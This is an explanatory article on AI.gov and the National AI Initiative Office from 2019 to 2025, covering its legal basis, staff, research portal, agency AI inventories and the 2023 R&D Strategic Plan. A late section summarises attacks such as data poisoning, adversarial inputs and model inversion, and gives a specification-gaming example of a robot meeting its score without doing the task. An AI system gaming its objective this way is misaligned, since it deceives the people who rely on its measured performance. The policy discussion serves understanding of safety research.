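# AI.gov and the National AI Initiative Office under President Biden, 2021 to 2025

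## The law, the office and the first AI.gov, 2019 to January 2021

AI.gov is a United States government web address. Between March 2019 and January 2021, it led to a section of President Donald Trump's White House website that promoted the administration's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2021, under President Joe Biden, it became the public site of the National AI Initiative Office (the Office). Congress had ordered the creation of this small coordinating office within the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and coordinates federal research policy.

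Federal AI policy in these years was spread across executive orders, budget supplements, agency strategies and one division of a defence act, and the White House used AI.gov to gather the pieces for the general public. The site had no legal force, but its contents show what officials chose to tell people about the policy, and in whose name. Readers can compare those contents with the law that established the Office, which is also on record.

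### The site of March 2019

On 11 February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative. A fact sheet of the same day, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Is Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, described this as an instruction to federal agencies to give AI research priority when they invest. (The National AI Initiative, which Congress ordered two years later, is a different thing with a confusingly similar name.)

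The website followed on 19 March. Michael Kratsios, a senior technology official at OSTP, announced it at a conference and called it a "real hub for all the AI projects being done across the agencies". According to FedScoop's *The White House now has a special webpage for its AI efforts*, the new domain only redirected visitors to a whitehouse.gov page that was essentially the executive order rewritten for a general audience. FedScoop also noticed a change of mind, since only three months earlier Lynne Parker, OSTP's assistant director for AI, had answered calls for a national strategy document by arguing that a strategy could exist without being in a PDF.

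The National Archives keeps the site as it stood in January 2021, after nearly two years of updates, so the only records of its original form are press accounts. The site was titled *Artificial Intelligence for the American People*, and the White House arranged it under four themes.

"AI for American Innovation" covered research: federal spending, supercomputers, shared datasets, technical standards and the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which sets out the government's priorities for the AI research it funds. "AI for American Industry" dealt with transport, health care, finance and agriculture, and stressed removing regulatory barriers, as Digital Watch's *US government launches AI-dedicated website* described it at the time. "AI for the American Worker" covered training and other workforce programmes. Most of the material on risk was under the last theme, the White House's *AI with American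 Values*, whose stated goal was AI that is "understandable, trustworthy, robust, and safe". It covered research into systems that explain their outputs, defences against tampering with training data, worries about lost jobs, and the AI principles that the United States and other members of the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies) had adopted in May 2019.

Five lists of resources accompanied the themes: strategic documents, fact sheets, informational material, international material, and speeches, testimony and interviews. By January 2021 the main list, the White House's *Key Strategic Documents*, had 26 entries, all from Trump's presidency, although Engadget's *White House launches site to highlight AI initiatives* (2019) had reported that the site included the Obama administration's research plan at its launch. Bur (2019), in *How the White House just boosted America's AI focus*, wrote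 that the site presented fifteen agencies as leading federal AI work, but she listed only fourteen, from the Pentagon's research agency to the Department of Agriculture.

Two days after the launch, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained in *White House Launches AI Website, Questions About Public Input Remain* (2019) that the site gave the public no way to respond. In 2018, EPIC and nearly 100 experts and scientific organisations had petitioned for public input into the work of the Select Committee on AI, the group of senior agency officials who coordinated federal AI research. The petition succeeded, and the White House later recorded that the Select Committee had asked for public comments before it updated the Strategic Plan in 2019. The administration did not use AI.gov for that consultation.

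### An AI law inside a defence act

A president can revoke an executive order, so a more durable arrangement needed Congress. On 12 March 2020, Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, and Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, introduced a bill to create one in the House of Representatives. The bill already included a coordination office under OSTP, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' summary, *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*. The committee Democrats' *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists Amazon Web Services, IBM, Carnegie Mellon University and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, among the endorsers.

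The bill "died in committee", according to LegiScan's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020). But an act of the same name became law as one division of the 2021 fiscal year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual act that sets US defence policy.

Trump vetoed that act on 23 December 2020. His message, printed in the Congressional Record's *Proceedings and Debates of the 116th Congress, Second Session* (2020), objected that the act did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. He also objected that it would rename military bases, limit the use of military construction money in emergencies, slow the spread of 5G networks and restrict the withdrawal of troops from Afghanistan, Germany and South Korea. He did not mention AI. The House voted to override the veto on 28 December by 322 to 87, and the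 Senate did the same on 1 January 2021 by 81 to 13. SpaceNews reported that this was the first time Congress had overturned a Trump veto.

Those large majorities voted for a $740.5 billion defence bill, so the votes are very weak evidence of how many members of Congress wanted an AI office. The earlier bill had sponsors from both parties, which is better evidence that the idea had bipartisan support.

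The National AI Initiative Act directs the president to establish the National AI Initiative, a federal programme of AI research, education and coordination. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* sets out four purposes:

- to ensure continued US leadership in AI research and development;
- to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI systems, in government and in business;
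- to prepare the workforce for AI in every part of the economy and society;
- to coordinate AI research among the civilian agencies, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, so that each informs the work of the others.

A coordinating office could hope to do only the last of these by itself. Congress also set the Initiative to end ten years after 1 January 2021.

### What the Office had to do, and what it could not do

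The Act requires the director of OSTP to set up the Office and appoint its head, and it gives that head four duties.

One duty is to provide technical and administrative support to two committees, one of agency officials and one of outside experts. This is secretarial work, though a good secretariat can have a fair amount of influence over what a committee reads and when.

The director must also serve as the point of contact on federal AI activities for groups including other agencies, companies, universities, nonprofit organisations, professional societies and state governments, to exchange "technical and programmatic information". In theory, a company could find out which agency funded what by asking a single office.

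The Office must also conduct regular public outreach to "diverse stakeholders", among whom the Act names civil rights and disability rights organisations. The Office could fulfil this duty without taking their views into account. In its list of activities for the Initiative as a whole, Congress went further and asked for outreach that takes public input into account, which is close to what EPIC had found lacking on the 2019 site.

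Finally, the director must promote access across the federal government to the technologies, best practices and expertise that come out of the Initiative. If the Department of Energy develops a useful method, the Office can recommend it to the Department of Agriculture, but it cannot make anyone adopt it.

That is the full list. Nothing in it allows the Office to write rules for companies, license AI systems or penalise anyone.

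The Office does not control money either. The committee of agency officials proposes a coordinated yearly budget for the Initiative to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House body that oversees agency budgets, and reports to Congress on the spending. The director of OSTP estimates even the Office's own funding needs. Press coverage sometimes overstated the Office's role. VentureBeat (2021) described an annual review of AI budgets led by the Office, a task that the Act assigns to the committee. The committee also has the legal duty to write a strategic plan.

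The Act does not require the Office to run a website either. A website is an obvious way to do outreach and answer enquiries, but the Office could have met those duties with a telephone line and a calendar of meetings. Officials chose to publish the material that the Office later put on AI.gov.

The Act sets no headcount for the Office. It requires "sufficient" staff, including some "detailed" from other agencies, which means that their home agencies lend them for a time. The yearly funding estimate must include a summary of what each agency has agreed to contribute. An office staffed this way is cheap and quick to start, and it can borrow specialists it could never hire. But it depends on the goodwill of the agencies it is supposed to coordinate, and it loses people whenever those agencies recall them. Parker, who became its first director, was herself on loan to OSTP from a professorship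 at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, according to her OECD profile, *Lynne Parker*.

### How the four bodies fitted together

The director of OSTP appoints the head of the Office, and also sets up and co-chairs the committee of agency officials, which the Act calls the Interagency Committee. The committee is part of the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level council through which presidents coordinate science policy.

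The White House already had a committee it could use, the Select Committee on AI, which was created in May 2018, as reported in FedScoop's *White House announces creation of Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The National Science and Technology Council's *Charter of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* originally gave seats to senior research officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the research agencies of the military and the intelligence services, and to representatives of OMB and the National Security Council. In early January 2021 the White House enlarged the Select Committee, made it permanent and designated it as the committee that the Act required. Under the 2018 charter, the military's research agency had been one of three co-chairs. Under the Act, OSTP co-chairs the committee with an official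 from Commerce, the NSF or Energy, and those three agencies rotate yearly.

ACM SIGAI, a society of AI researchers, told its members that the Select Committee would oversee the Office. The people with programmes and budgets sat on the committee, and the Office therefore served it much as a company secretary serves a board.

The National AI Advisory Committee was outside this chain. The secretary of commerce appoints its members from universities, companies, civil society groups and federal laboratories. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, they advise the president and the Office on thirteen matters, including American competitiveness, the balance of funding, legal accountability and "progress toward artificial general intelligence". They also report to Congress at least once every three years.

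NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) describes the committee as solely advisory, and its unpaid members serve at the commerce secretary's discretion. The charter assigns support for the committee to NIST, the standards institute within the Department of Commerce, at a cost of about $750,000 a year and two full-time staff. That support was formally the first of the Office's duties, but by 2024, at least, much of the work fell to NIST. The committee did not yet exist in January 2021. The Department of Commerce set it up later that year, as ITPro's *Commerce Department creates an artificial intelligence committee* reported.

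### The founding, 12 January 2021

OSTP founded the Office on 12 January 2021, eleven days after the Act became law and eight days before Biden took office. Parker, by then deputy chief technology officer of the United States, was its founding director. VentureBeat pointed out that it was awkward for the White House to celebrate an office that existed because Congress had overridden the president's veto.

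The White House did not mention the veto in its announcement. It presented the Act as a sign of bipartisan support for what the administration had been doing all along, and listed seven items of Trump policy that Congress had written into law or expanded:

- the American AI Initiative's five lines of effort, namely research investment, access to federal data and computing, technical standards, the workforce and work with allies;
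- the Select Committee on AI;
- the national AI research institutes, which the White House and the NSF had announced in 2020;
- regular updates to the Strategic Plan;
- work on technical standards, now with a framework for assessing AI risks;
- access to data and computing, now with a plan for a National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of both for researchers;
- the yearly tally of federal spending on AI research.

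Much of this is fair. For example, the Act requires a strategic plan, updated at least every three years, and a yearly budget report. The claim about the Select Committee is looser, because the Act only requires OSTP to "establish or designate" a committee, and the White House chose this one. The announcement also credited the administration with the "first ever national AI strategy", but VentureBeat traced the first national research strategy to Barack Obama's last year in office and found Trump's revision largely consistent with it. The list omits two of Congress's other provisions, the Advisory Committee and the outreach to civil rights and disability rights groups.

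The larger overstatement was about the Office itself. The White House said it was "charged with overseeing and implementing the United States national AI strategy" and would be the "central hub" for federal AI research and policymaking. The Act gave the Office four much narrower duties. These included supporting a committee that coordinates a strategy and serving as a point of contact, but not overseeing the strategy or making policy.

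In its last days, the Trump administration revised AI.gov's page on the executive order. The White House used the page to present the new Office as the overseer of national strategy and as one of the "actions of the Trump Administration". The site did not mention that the president had vetoed the law that provided for the Office.

Parker kept her post under Biden. In a profile that spring, the Associated Press called her "America's first AI czar", which suggests the power to give orders. Helen Greiner, a robotics entrepreneur who had worked in the same laboratory as Parker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the job in terms closer to the statute, telling the reporter that Parker had chosen "to try to herd a lot of cats together". By then Parker had a new website for this work, which the White House had announced on 5 May in *The Biden Administration Launches AI.gov* (2021).

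## The Office's own site, May 2021 to September 2023

The new AI.gov opened on 5 May 2021, four months after the Office did. Like the 2019 site, it gathered federal material on AI in one place. It belonged to an office with a legal duty to answer enquiries and reach the public, whereas the 2019 site had been a section of a president's website. The original pages are no longer at the live address. Their contents survive mainly in the launch announcement, in excerpts that other websites copied and in press reports.

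### What the site held

The White House announced that the site would give the public information on federal work towards trustworthy AI. It promised policy documents, examples of AI in use, and news from agencies and advisory boards. Kei Koizumi, the acting director of OSTP, called the site "a more accessible window into the initiatives underway across federal agencies".

FedScoop's *The federal government gets a central AI website in AI.gov* described an archive of AI laws and executive orders, a collection of recent reports and agency news, and pages explaining the Office and the committees, working groups and task forces. Those last pages may have been the most useful, because so many of the bodies had similar names. The newest publication on the site was the two-month-old final report of the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body that Congress had created in 2018. The report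 found the government unprepared for the role it would have to play.

An introductory text by the Office's director set out the strategy. Parker, in *Artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of the most impactful technologies*, divided it into six "pillars":

- **Research and development:** giving AI priority in the research that the government funds.
- **Research infrastructure:** providing the computers, datasets and test facilities that researchers need.
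- **Trustworthy AI:** developing technical standards and forms of governance, so that people have grounds to rely on a system.
- **Workforce:** training people to build AI and to work with it.
- **International engagement:** cooperating with other countries on research and on principles for AI.
- **Government and national security:** using trustworthy AI in the agencies' own work, including defence.

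The change of president altered the plan very little. Its first five parts correspond closely to the five lines of effort in Trump's American AI Initiative of 2019, and Parker wrote that many of the policies behind the new Initiative had come from Trump's executive order. Trump had covered the sixth in a separate order, issued in December 2020, on federal agencies' use of AI.

The emphasis did change. The 2019 site had devoted one of its four themes to industry and stressed the removal of regulatory barriers, and that theme had no counterpart among the six pillars. Most of the 2019 material on risk had come under the last of the four themes, whereas Parker raised job losses, discrimination and threats to human rights before she described the strategy. The word "trustworthy" also appears in two of her pillars.

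Parker also defined the word at greater length, listing ten qualities where the 2019 site had named four. Her list began with "lawful, fair, unbiased", and she added that there must be processes to monitor and evaluate a system regularly. Her definition gives agencies qualities to consider but does not set how fair or accurate a system has to be.

### EPIC's response

EPIC's *White House Launches Website for National AI Initiative, AI.gov* (2021) appeared on the day of the launch. The privacy group highlighted two of the site's six pillars, "Advancing Trustworthy AI" and "International Cooperation", and noted that the site embraced the AI principles of the OECD and the G20. EPIC also restated its position that the White House and Congress should put human rights ahead of AI adoption. It wanted the OECD principles and the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, a civil society text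 from 2018, to be the baseline for regulation.

The Office could agree with much of this and still rank the priorities differently. An official who wants trustworthy AI everywhere will expect to fix rights problems as AI is adopted, while EPIC's ranking implies that some systems should be delayed or never introduced.

EPIC's tone was milder than in 2019, when it had complained that the site gave the public no way to respond. The Office now accepted suggestions through the website, according to Executive Gov's *National AI Initiative Office Launches Online Portal for Programs, Initiatives*. That is a weak form of consultation, since outsiders cannot see what other people send in or what officials do with it. EPIC had reason to care about this because it had successfully sued to open the records and meetings of the National Security Commission on AI, whose report was the newest item on the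 site.

### A staff of five

FedScoop reported that Parker, the Office's director, had four policy advisers at the launch, so the Office had at most five people. She was also still deputy federal chief technology officer.

Parker nonetheless represented federal AI policy in public. In *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe's approach to regulation*, Reilly (2021) reported her remarks at a Fortune conference that November. She said that a patchwork of rules would not help innovation and that the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, was "a very good comprehensive approach that the U.S. should consider". The remark was striking from a White House official, but her office had no power to act on it.

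Lynne Parker, the Office's founding director, still held the post on 3 February 2022, when *OSTP's Continuing Work on AI Technology* (Parker and Richardson, 2022) listed her as director on the White House website. She left that summer. An OSTP spokesperson told FedScoop that she had been on a four-year "loan" from the University of Tennessee and would return in time for the new academic year (*White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker*, 2022).

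FedScoop could not establish who would replace her. By February 2023 OSTP had appointed Mark Latonero as deputy director, according to Cooper (2023), *OSTP Names Mark Latonero National AI Initiative Office Deputy Director*. He came from NIST, where he had worked on a framework for managing the risks of AI. Cooper did not name a director above him. The top post may have been vacant for half a year or more, or someone may have filled it with little publicity.

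The Office had so few staff that much depended on individual advisers. Tess deBlanc-Knowles spent more than two years at OSTP as a senior policy adviser in the Office, according to the NSF, which made her its director's special assistant for AI in December 2023. In that time she co-chaired the task force that planned the National AI Research Resource, oversaw the 2023 update of the National AI R&D Strategic Plan and led work on a national strategy for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing the individuals in it.

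### The AI Researchers Portal

On 17 December 2021 the Office added the AI Researchers Portal to AI.gov. It built the portal with other agencies and with NITRD, the office that coordinates federal research on networking and information technology. Officials described the portal as "a central connection to many federally-supported resources", according to Route Fifty's *White House AI Initiative Launches Public Research Support Tools*. Hunter (2022) listed five parts of the portal in *OSTP Launches AI Researchers Portal*.

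One was a guide to federal funding for first-time applicants. It highlighted Challenge.gov, where agencies post prize competitions, and Research.gov, a system for submitting proposals, according to Potomac Officers Club's *White House Office Launches Public Portal to Advance AI Projects*.

The programme directory went with it. According to Rocking Robots, a robotics news site, the government had at least 140 grant programmes for AI researchers at the launch. NITRD later said the directory listed over 220. The higher count could reflect new programmes or more thorough listing. Users of the later version could filter it by agency, topic and whether a programme supported "core AI" or the use of AI in another field, such as materials discovery.

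The data section linked to federal collections, including NASA's open data, weather and ocean data from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and repositories supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The testbed inventory covered 40 federally funded facilities where researchers could try out systems under controlled conditions. Visitors could search it by host, funder or field, and separate physical sites from virtual ones.

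Suppose that in early 2022 a professor at a small university wanted to train a model to spot wildfires in satellite images, but her department had no large computer. Going by Rocking Robots' account, she would have found at least six programmes in the site's computing section.

Two of them would have been no use to her. NIH's STRIDES Initiative helps biomedical researchers use commercial cloud services, and the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium offered supercomputer time for research on the pandemic. The NSF funded the other four:

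- CloudBank, which gives researchers access to commercial clouds (the NSF names Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the providers);
- XSEDE, which allocated time on supercomputers at universities and research centres;
- Open Science Grid, which pools computing capacity across institutions and works best for large numbers of small, separate jobs;
- Neocortex, an experimental machine built for AI.

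XSEDE or CloudBank would probably have suited her best. She would then have left AI.gov and applied to that programme under its own rules, in competition with everyone else who wanted the same hours. If she had come back a year later, she would have needed a different link, because the NSF replaced XSEDE with a programme called ACCESS in 2022. (ACCESS is free to researchers, according to the University of Texas at El Paso's guide, UTEP's *National Resources*.)

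So the portal could have saved her some days of searching, which would be especially useful to someone without well-connected colleagues. But it added no computing time. Parker described the shortage when she left in 2022, telling Federal News Network that the ways into AI research were "too often accessible only by a limited few researchers", mostly at large technology companies, well-resourced universities and national laboratories. The National AI Research Resource, then still being planned, was supposed to ease it.

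AIwire's *National AI Initiative Office Launches AI Researchers Portal* (2022) connected the portal with the Office's role as a central point of contact. This fits the law better than Route Fifty's account, which was that the portal fulfilled the Office's duty to promote access to new technologies and expertise across the federal government. That duty concerns federal agencies, and the portal mainly served researchers outside them.

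### Counting the government's own uses of AI

By mid-2022 AI.gov also listed more than 20 AI strategies and related documents from agencies. In her interview with Federal News Network, Parker said that agencies "are acting on these reports". The AI use case inventories were a better test of what agencies were doing. Trump's order of December 2020 required each agency to list its current and planned uses of AI every year and publish the list, leaving out classified or sensitive uses and those for research and development.

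A council of the agencies' chief information officers issued a template in October 2021. It had fields for each use's name, a contact, a summary, the stage of development and whether the public could see the entry. The first lists followed in 2022.

Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) was one of two studies that tested how well agencies complied. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho searched for evidence from more than 200 federal agencies. They could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements in two executive orders and one act, and found that "roughly half or more" of agencies had failed to file an inventory. They suspected that the causes were a "leadership vacuum" and a lack of capacity. Their method could detect only what agencies had made public, so an agency that did the work without publishing it would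 have counted as a failure.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had access to more information than the Stanford researchers. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws on the lists that agencies had sent to OMB for the 2022 fiscal year. Of the 23 large civilian agencies GAO examined, 20 had submitted lists, which contained 1,241 uses in total. The agencies had marked 888 of these as public. The Department of Energy had reported 117 uses and marked none as public, which suggests that secrecy or carelessly completed forms explain part of what the Stanford researchers could not find.

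GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 lists. Thirteen agencies had left out required information, and 346 entries lacked a stage of development. Nine agencies had included 277 research projects that the order exempted, more than a fifth of all entries. Four had listed some uses twice. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

Many of these errors were clerical, and some were not entirely the agencies' fault. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development, and its officials explained that the template's options did not fit their systems and included no "other". But the missing stages matter, because people need that column to find out whether an agency's software is already making judgements about them. GAO could confirm only 228 of the 1,241 uses as in operation.

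GAO asked the 15 agencies to correct their lists. The Department of Homeland Security sent its 2023 inventory as evidence of progress, but GAO found gaps remained.

### From AI.gov to GitHub

In the autumn of 2023, shortly before Biden's executive order on AI, the administration combined the agencies' public lists into one database of 710 entries on AI.gov. FedScoop's *U.S. government discloses more than 700 AI use cases* described a new page for it on a site whose front page otherwise read "NEW AI.GOV COMING SOON". Parker, who had worked on the 2020 order, told the reporters that having everything in one place was "the whole point", though the total was at the low end of what she had expected.

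The database kept the weaknesses of the lists it drew on and added some new ones. FedScoop, which kept its own compilation, found that more than 20 published uses were missing. Nearly 400 entries did not specify an AI technique, and the database left out whether contractors or agency staff had built a system, even where agencies had disclosed it. It still listed a State Department project that the department had told FedScoop was over. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, said that definitions were "a little bit squishy". He also called means of enforcement "somewhat nonexistent", and the Office could not supply any.

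OMB tightened the AI use case inventory process in 2024. Its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to report figures even on uses they did not have to list individually. By then Congress had also written the inventory requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act, which OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) cites as part of its legal basis.

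OMB published the results that December on its own page on GitHub, a website for sharing code. FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) counted 1,757 uses at 37 agencies. Agencies had labelled 227 of these as affecting people's rights or safety, 145 of them at Veterans Affairs. Agencies now had to stop any such use that lacked the required safeguards by 1 December, unless it had an extension or waiver. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses by mid-December, which suggests that some still lacked one after the deadline.

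The latest edition covers 2025, and OMB updated it on 14 April 2026. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, including 445 uses labelled "high-impact", the Trump administration's replacement for the rights and safety labels. About half of the uses, 1,818, were deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

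| Inventory | Uses | Agencies | Where the combined figures appeared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | 1,241 (888 public) | 20 | GAO's audit | GAO |
| 2023 | 710 | not given | AI.gov | FedScoop |
| 2024 | 1,757 | 37 | OMB's GitHub page | FedScoop |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 56 | OMB's GitHub page | Government Executive |

These figures are a poor measure of how fast the government adopted AI. Sources disagree even on the size of the latest rise. Government Executive reports 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* implies a 2024 total of about 2,100, perhaps because agencies added entries after the first publication.

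The number of AI uses an agency reports can depend heavily on the reporting rules. NASA, for example, reported 390 uses for fiscal year 2022, 18 for 2024 and 425 for 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the 2025 increase came from a change in reporting, chiefly the inclusion of research projects, and that actual use had not changed significantly. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) changed the reporting rules again by letting agencies report off-the-shelf commercial products in consolidated form.

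Some of the growth is surely real. At 11 agencies that GAO examined, reported uses nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, and uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, increased ninefold. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the 2025 rise probably reflected both better reporting and new uses, as well as NASA's contribution.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had explained in 2024 how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses of AI. The 2025 list was longer but left out much of that detail.

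## The strategy documents and reports of 2023

The inventories covered the AI that agencies used. For the AI research that agencies paid for, Congress wanted a plan. Under the U.S. Code, the committee of agency officials had two years from 1 January 2021 to write one, and then had to update it at least every three years. The plan had to set "goals, priorities, and metrics" for how agencies would handle seven matters:

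- areas of AI research that need federal leadership and investment;
- long-term funding for interdisciplinary research;
- research on ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias and other societal issues;
- representative datasets that protect privacy;
- computing, networking and data facilities;
- education and workforce training;
- the network of national AI research institutes.

The administration released the National AI R&D Strategic Plan on 23 May 2023, almost five months after the deadline. That is the date of both the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023) and NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, gives 4 May for its unofficial copy of the full text, *National Artificial Intelligence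 Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). This is probably a mix-up with a package of AI measures from that day, since the White House's announcement of the package, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), does not mention the plan.

The delay probably did little harm, because agencies still had the 2019 plan and officials judged its strategies broadly valid. It also allowed the new plan to mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

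NITRD hosted the plan on its own website. The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) directed readers to that copy and cited AI.gov only for pages on federal hiring and immigration. It is unclear whether AI.gov also hosted a copy.

### From seven strategies to nine

MeriTalk's *National AI R&D Plan Update Introduces New Focus on Public-Private Collabs* lists the seven strategies in the first plan, from October 2016. The Trump administration kept all seven in 2019 and added an eighth, on partnerships with the private sector. According to NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), commenters had found every part of the 2016 plan still relevant but wanted more attention to trustworthy AI and to business. The Biden administration reaffirmed the eight strategies and added a ninth, on international collaboration.

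Three administrations added to the list and none removed anything, perhaps because the original headings were well chosen, or because they are so broad that none ever needs to be dropped.

The text under the headings changed more. In 2016, according to NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, most AI researchers believed that general AI was "still decades away". The 2023 plan makes general-purpose AI something for agencies to work towards, and describes models such as GPT-4 as having "skills that might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains". (General-purpose AI is a looser idea than general AI, so the two statements do not flatly conflict.)

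OSTP asked for public comments on the plan in February 2022 and received over 60 responses, most of which dealt with ethics or safety. The 2023 update of the National AI R&D Strategic Plan then changed the title of its first strategy from long-term AI research to "fundamental and responsible AI research".

### What research the plan asked for

Strategy 1, on long-term research, is one of the two longest, with ten lines of effort. They include work on robots, better chips, AI that uses less energy, and the theory of which problems AI can and cannot solve. Another is federated learning, which could let several hospitals, for example, train one model together while each keeps its patients' records on its own computers and shares only the updates to the model. Strategy 1 also calls for research to reduce false statements and harmful biases in generative AI.

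Strategy 2 covers what makes a team of people and AI effective, how to measure its performance, and how to give people the right amount of trust in a system's outputs. It warns that putting a "human in the loop" does not reliably catch errors and can make a system look fairer than it is. It also calls for "recorders" so that researchers can replay a failure and find its cause.

The third strategy covers ethical, legal and societal effects. It calls for measures of fairness, privacy and accountability, and for studies of how AI changes work, medicine and schools. Some well-known mathematical definitions of bias conflict, so researchers also need ways to choose between them in a real institution. The strategy also suggests that AI research might have review boards, as medicine does, that could steer researchers away from projects with likely harms and no clear benefit.

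Strategy 5 is about shared data and computing. Agencies should make their datasets easier to find, document where the data came from and add data on underrepresented groups. In one example, researchers would digitise the "redlining" maps of the 1930s to study past inequities in housing and avoid repeating them.

Strategy 6 covers standards and tests. In 2023 there were many benchmarks for accuracy and computing speed, but far fewer for trustworthiness. The strategy calls for ways to audit systems at scale and a government catalogue of approved tests drawn from independent researchers' work.

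Strategy 7 covers who belongs to the workforce and what they need to know. It raises concerns that academics were leaving for industry and that fewer citizens and permanent residents were starting doctorates. It also notes that half of the AI experts in American universities and companies came from abroad.

Strategy 8 describes kinds of partnership with companies, universities and charities, from joint research programmes to prize competitions. It also acknowledges that companies would probably leave any partnership that forced them to release their trained models, because those models are worth money.

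The new Strategy 9 has four parts: promoting trustworthy AI abroad, developing shared standards, exchanging researchers, and using AI on global problems such as disease and pollution. Some of this work was already under way, including a joint research programme with Australia's national science agency and an arrangement with the European Commission covering weather forecasting, emergencies, health, electricity grids and farming.

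Under the same strategy, agencies are to weigh the risks of working with countries that may not share democratic values, and to work with allies to keep advanced AI tools from adversaries. Openness and restriction conflict here, and the plan has no rule for choosing between them. International work was not one of the seven matters, but the Act listed cooperation with "strategic allies" among the Initiative's activities.

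### Safety, security and long-term risk

In Strategy 4, safety means preventing a system from causing new harm, and security means monitoring the system's integrity. The strategy's central question, which it leaves to researchers, is how much testing is enough before release when a system can respond differently to the same input or when nobody can fully explain its outputs.

The plan calls for safety methods that still work as models and datasets grow. One candidate is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program stays within set limits. The plan also calls for testing AI as part of a larger system, because components that pass their own tests can still fail in combination. It calls for tools that would let researchers outside the wealthiest organisations examine large models, because otherwise most of the people able to look for faults in a model would work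 for its developer.

The security part covers several kinds of attack. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns. In other attacks, someone alters a sound or image in a way that people don't notice but that changes how the AI system processes it. Model inversion extracts information that the model should not reveal. The security part recommends more research on red teaming, in which trusted people play the attacker, and on mathematical modelling of risks. It also describes a weakness in the supply chain. Most developers rely on the same few tools, so tampering with one could compromise many systems.

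Three sentences cover long-term risks, including "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", which might come about through AI that modifies itself. Another risk is that AI's deep entanglement in daily life might cause large social or environmental harm that nobody can yet predict. The third is specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical target without doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot that scores points for seeing no dirt could learn to face the wall. The passage describes these risks as hard to quantify and in need of more research.

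It was notable for a White House research plan to mention existential risk in May 2023, but the passage names no research method, agency or programme. Specification gaming is also an odd choice for a list of long-term risks, because any system that learns from an imperfect score can do it.

*The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) was in some ways more direct than the 2023 text about alignment, the match between an AI system's goals and those of its designers or users. It warned of "goal misspecification", where the programmed goals differ from the intended ones, and listed "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" among the subjects that needed more investment. Strategy 4 of the 2023 text mentions alignment once, in a list of open questions about security, as something that needs good metrics. Strategy 3 calls for "values-aligned" design, but this refers mainly to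 values such as privacy, fairness and accountability.

The 2019 plan called for methods for the safe creation, evaluation, deployment and "containment" of AI. The 2023 plan also made a smaller change, replacing "containment" with "monitoring". This may only reflect an editor's preference. Still, the 2023 plan named the largest danger openly but was vaguer about the work that might reduce it.

### The plan against the law

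The plan covers most of the seven matters at length. Strategy 5 covers datasets and computing, Strategy 7 covers education and training, and Strategies 3 and 4 cover most of the societal issues. Environmental questions are scattered. Strategy 1 discusses energy use, and Strategy 6 discusses the carbon footprint of models.

The plan mentions the research institutes several times, mostly as a good example of partnership, but sets no goal for the network. The administration handled the institutes separately, and on 4 May the NSF announced $140 million for seven new ones, which would bring the total to 25, according to the White House.

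Congress had also asked for priorities, but the plan hardly ranks the 47 lines of effort or themes in its nine strategies. Although it singles out research on assurance and trust as particularly important, an agency with money for three projects would get little help in choosing them.

The metrics are weaker still. AGORA's copy ends with nine of them:

- spending on AI research and development;
- spending on AI education and workforce development;
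- scholarships, fellowships and traineeships awarded;
- programmes that several agencies run together;
- programmes of that kind with partners outside the federal government;
- spending on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR);
- the number and diversity of the NAIRR's users;
- datasets available through the NAIRR;
- federally supported testbeds in NITRD's inventory.

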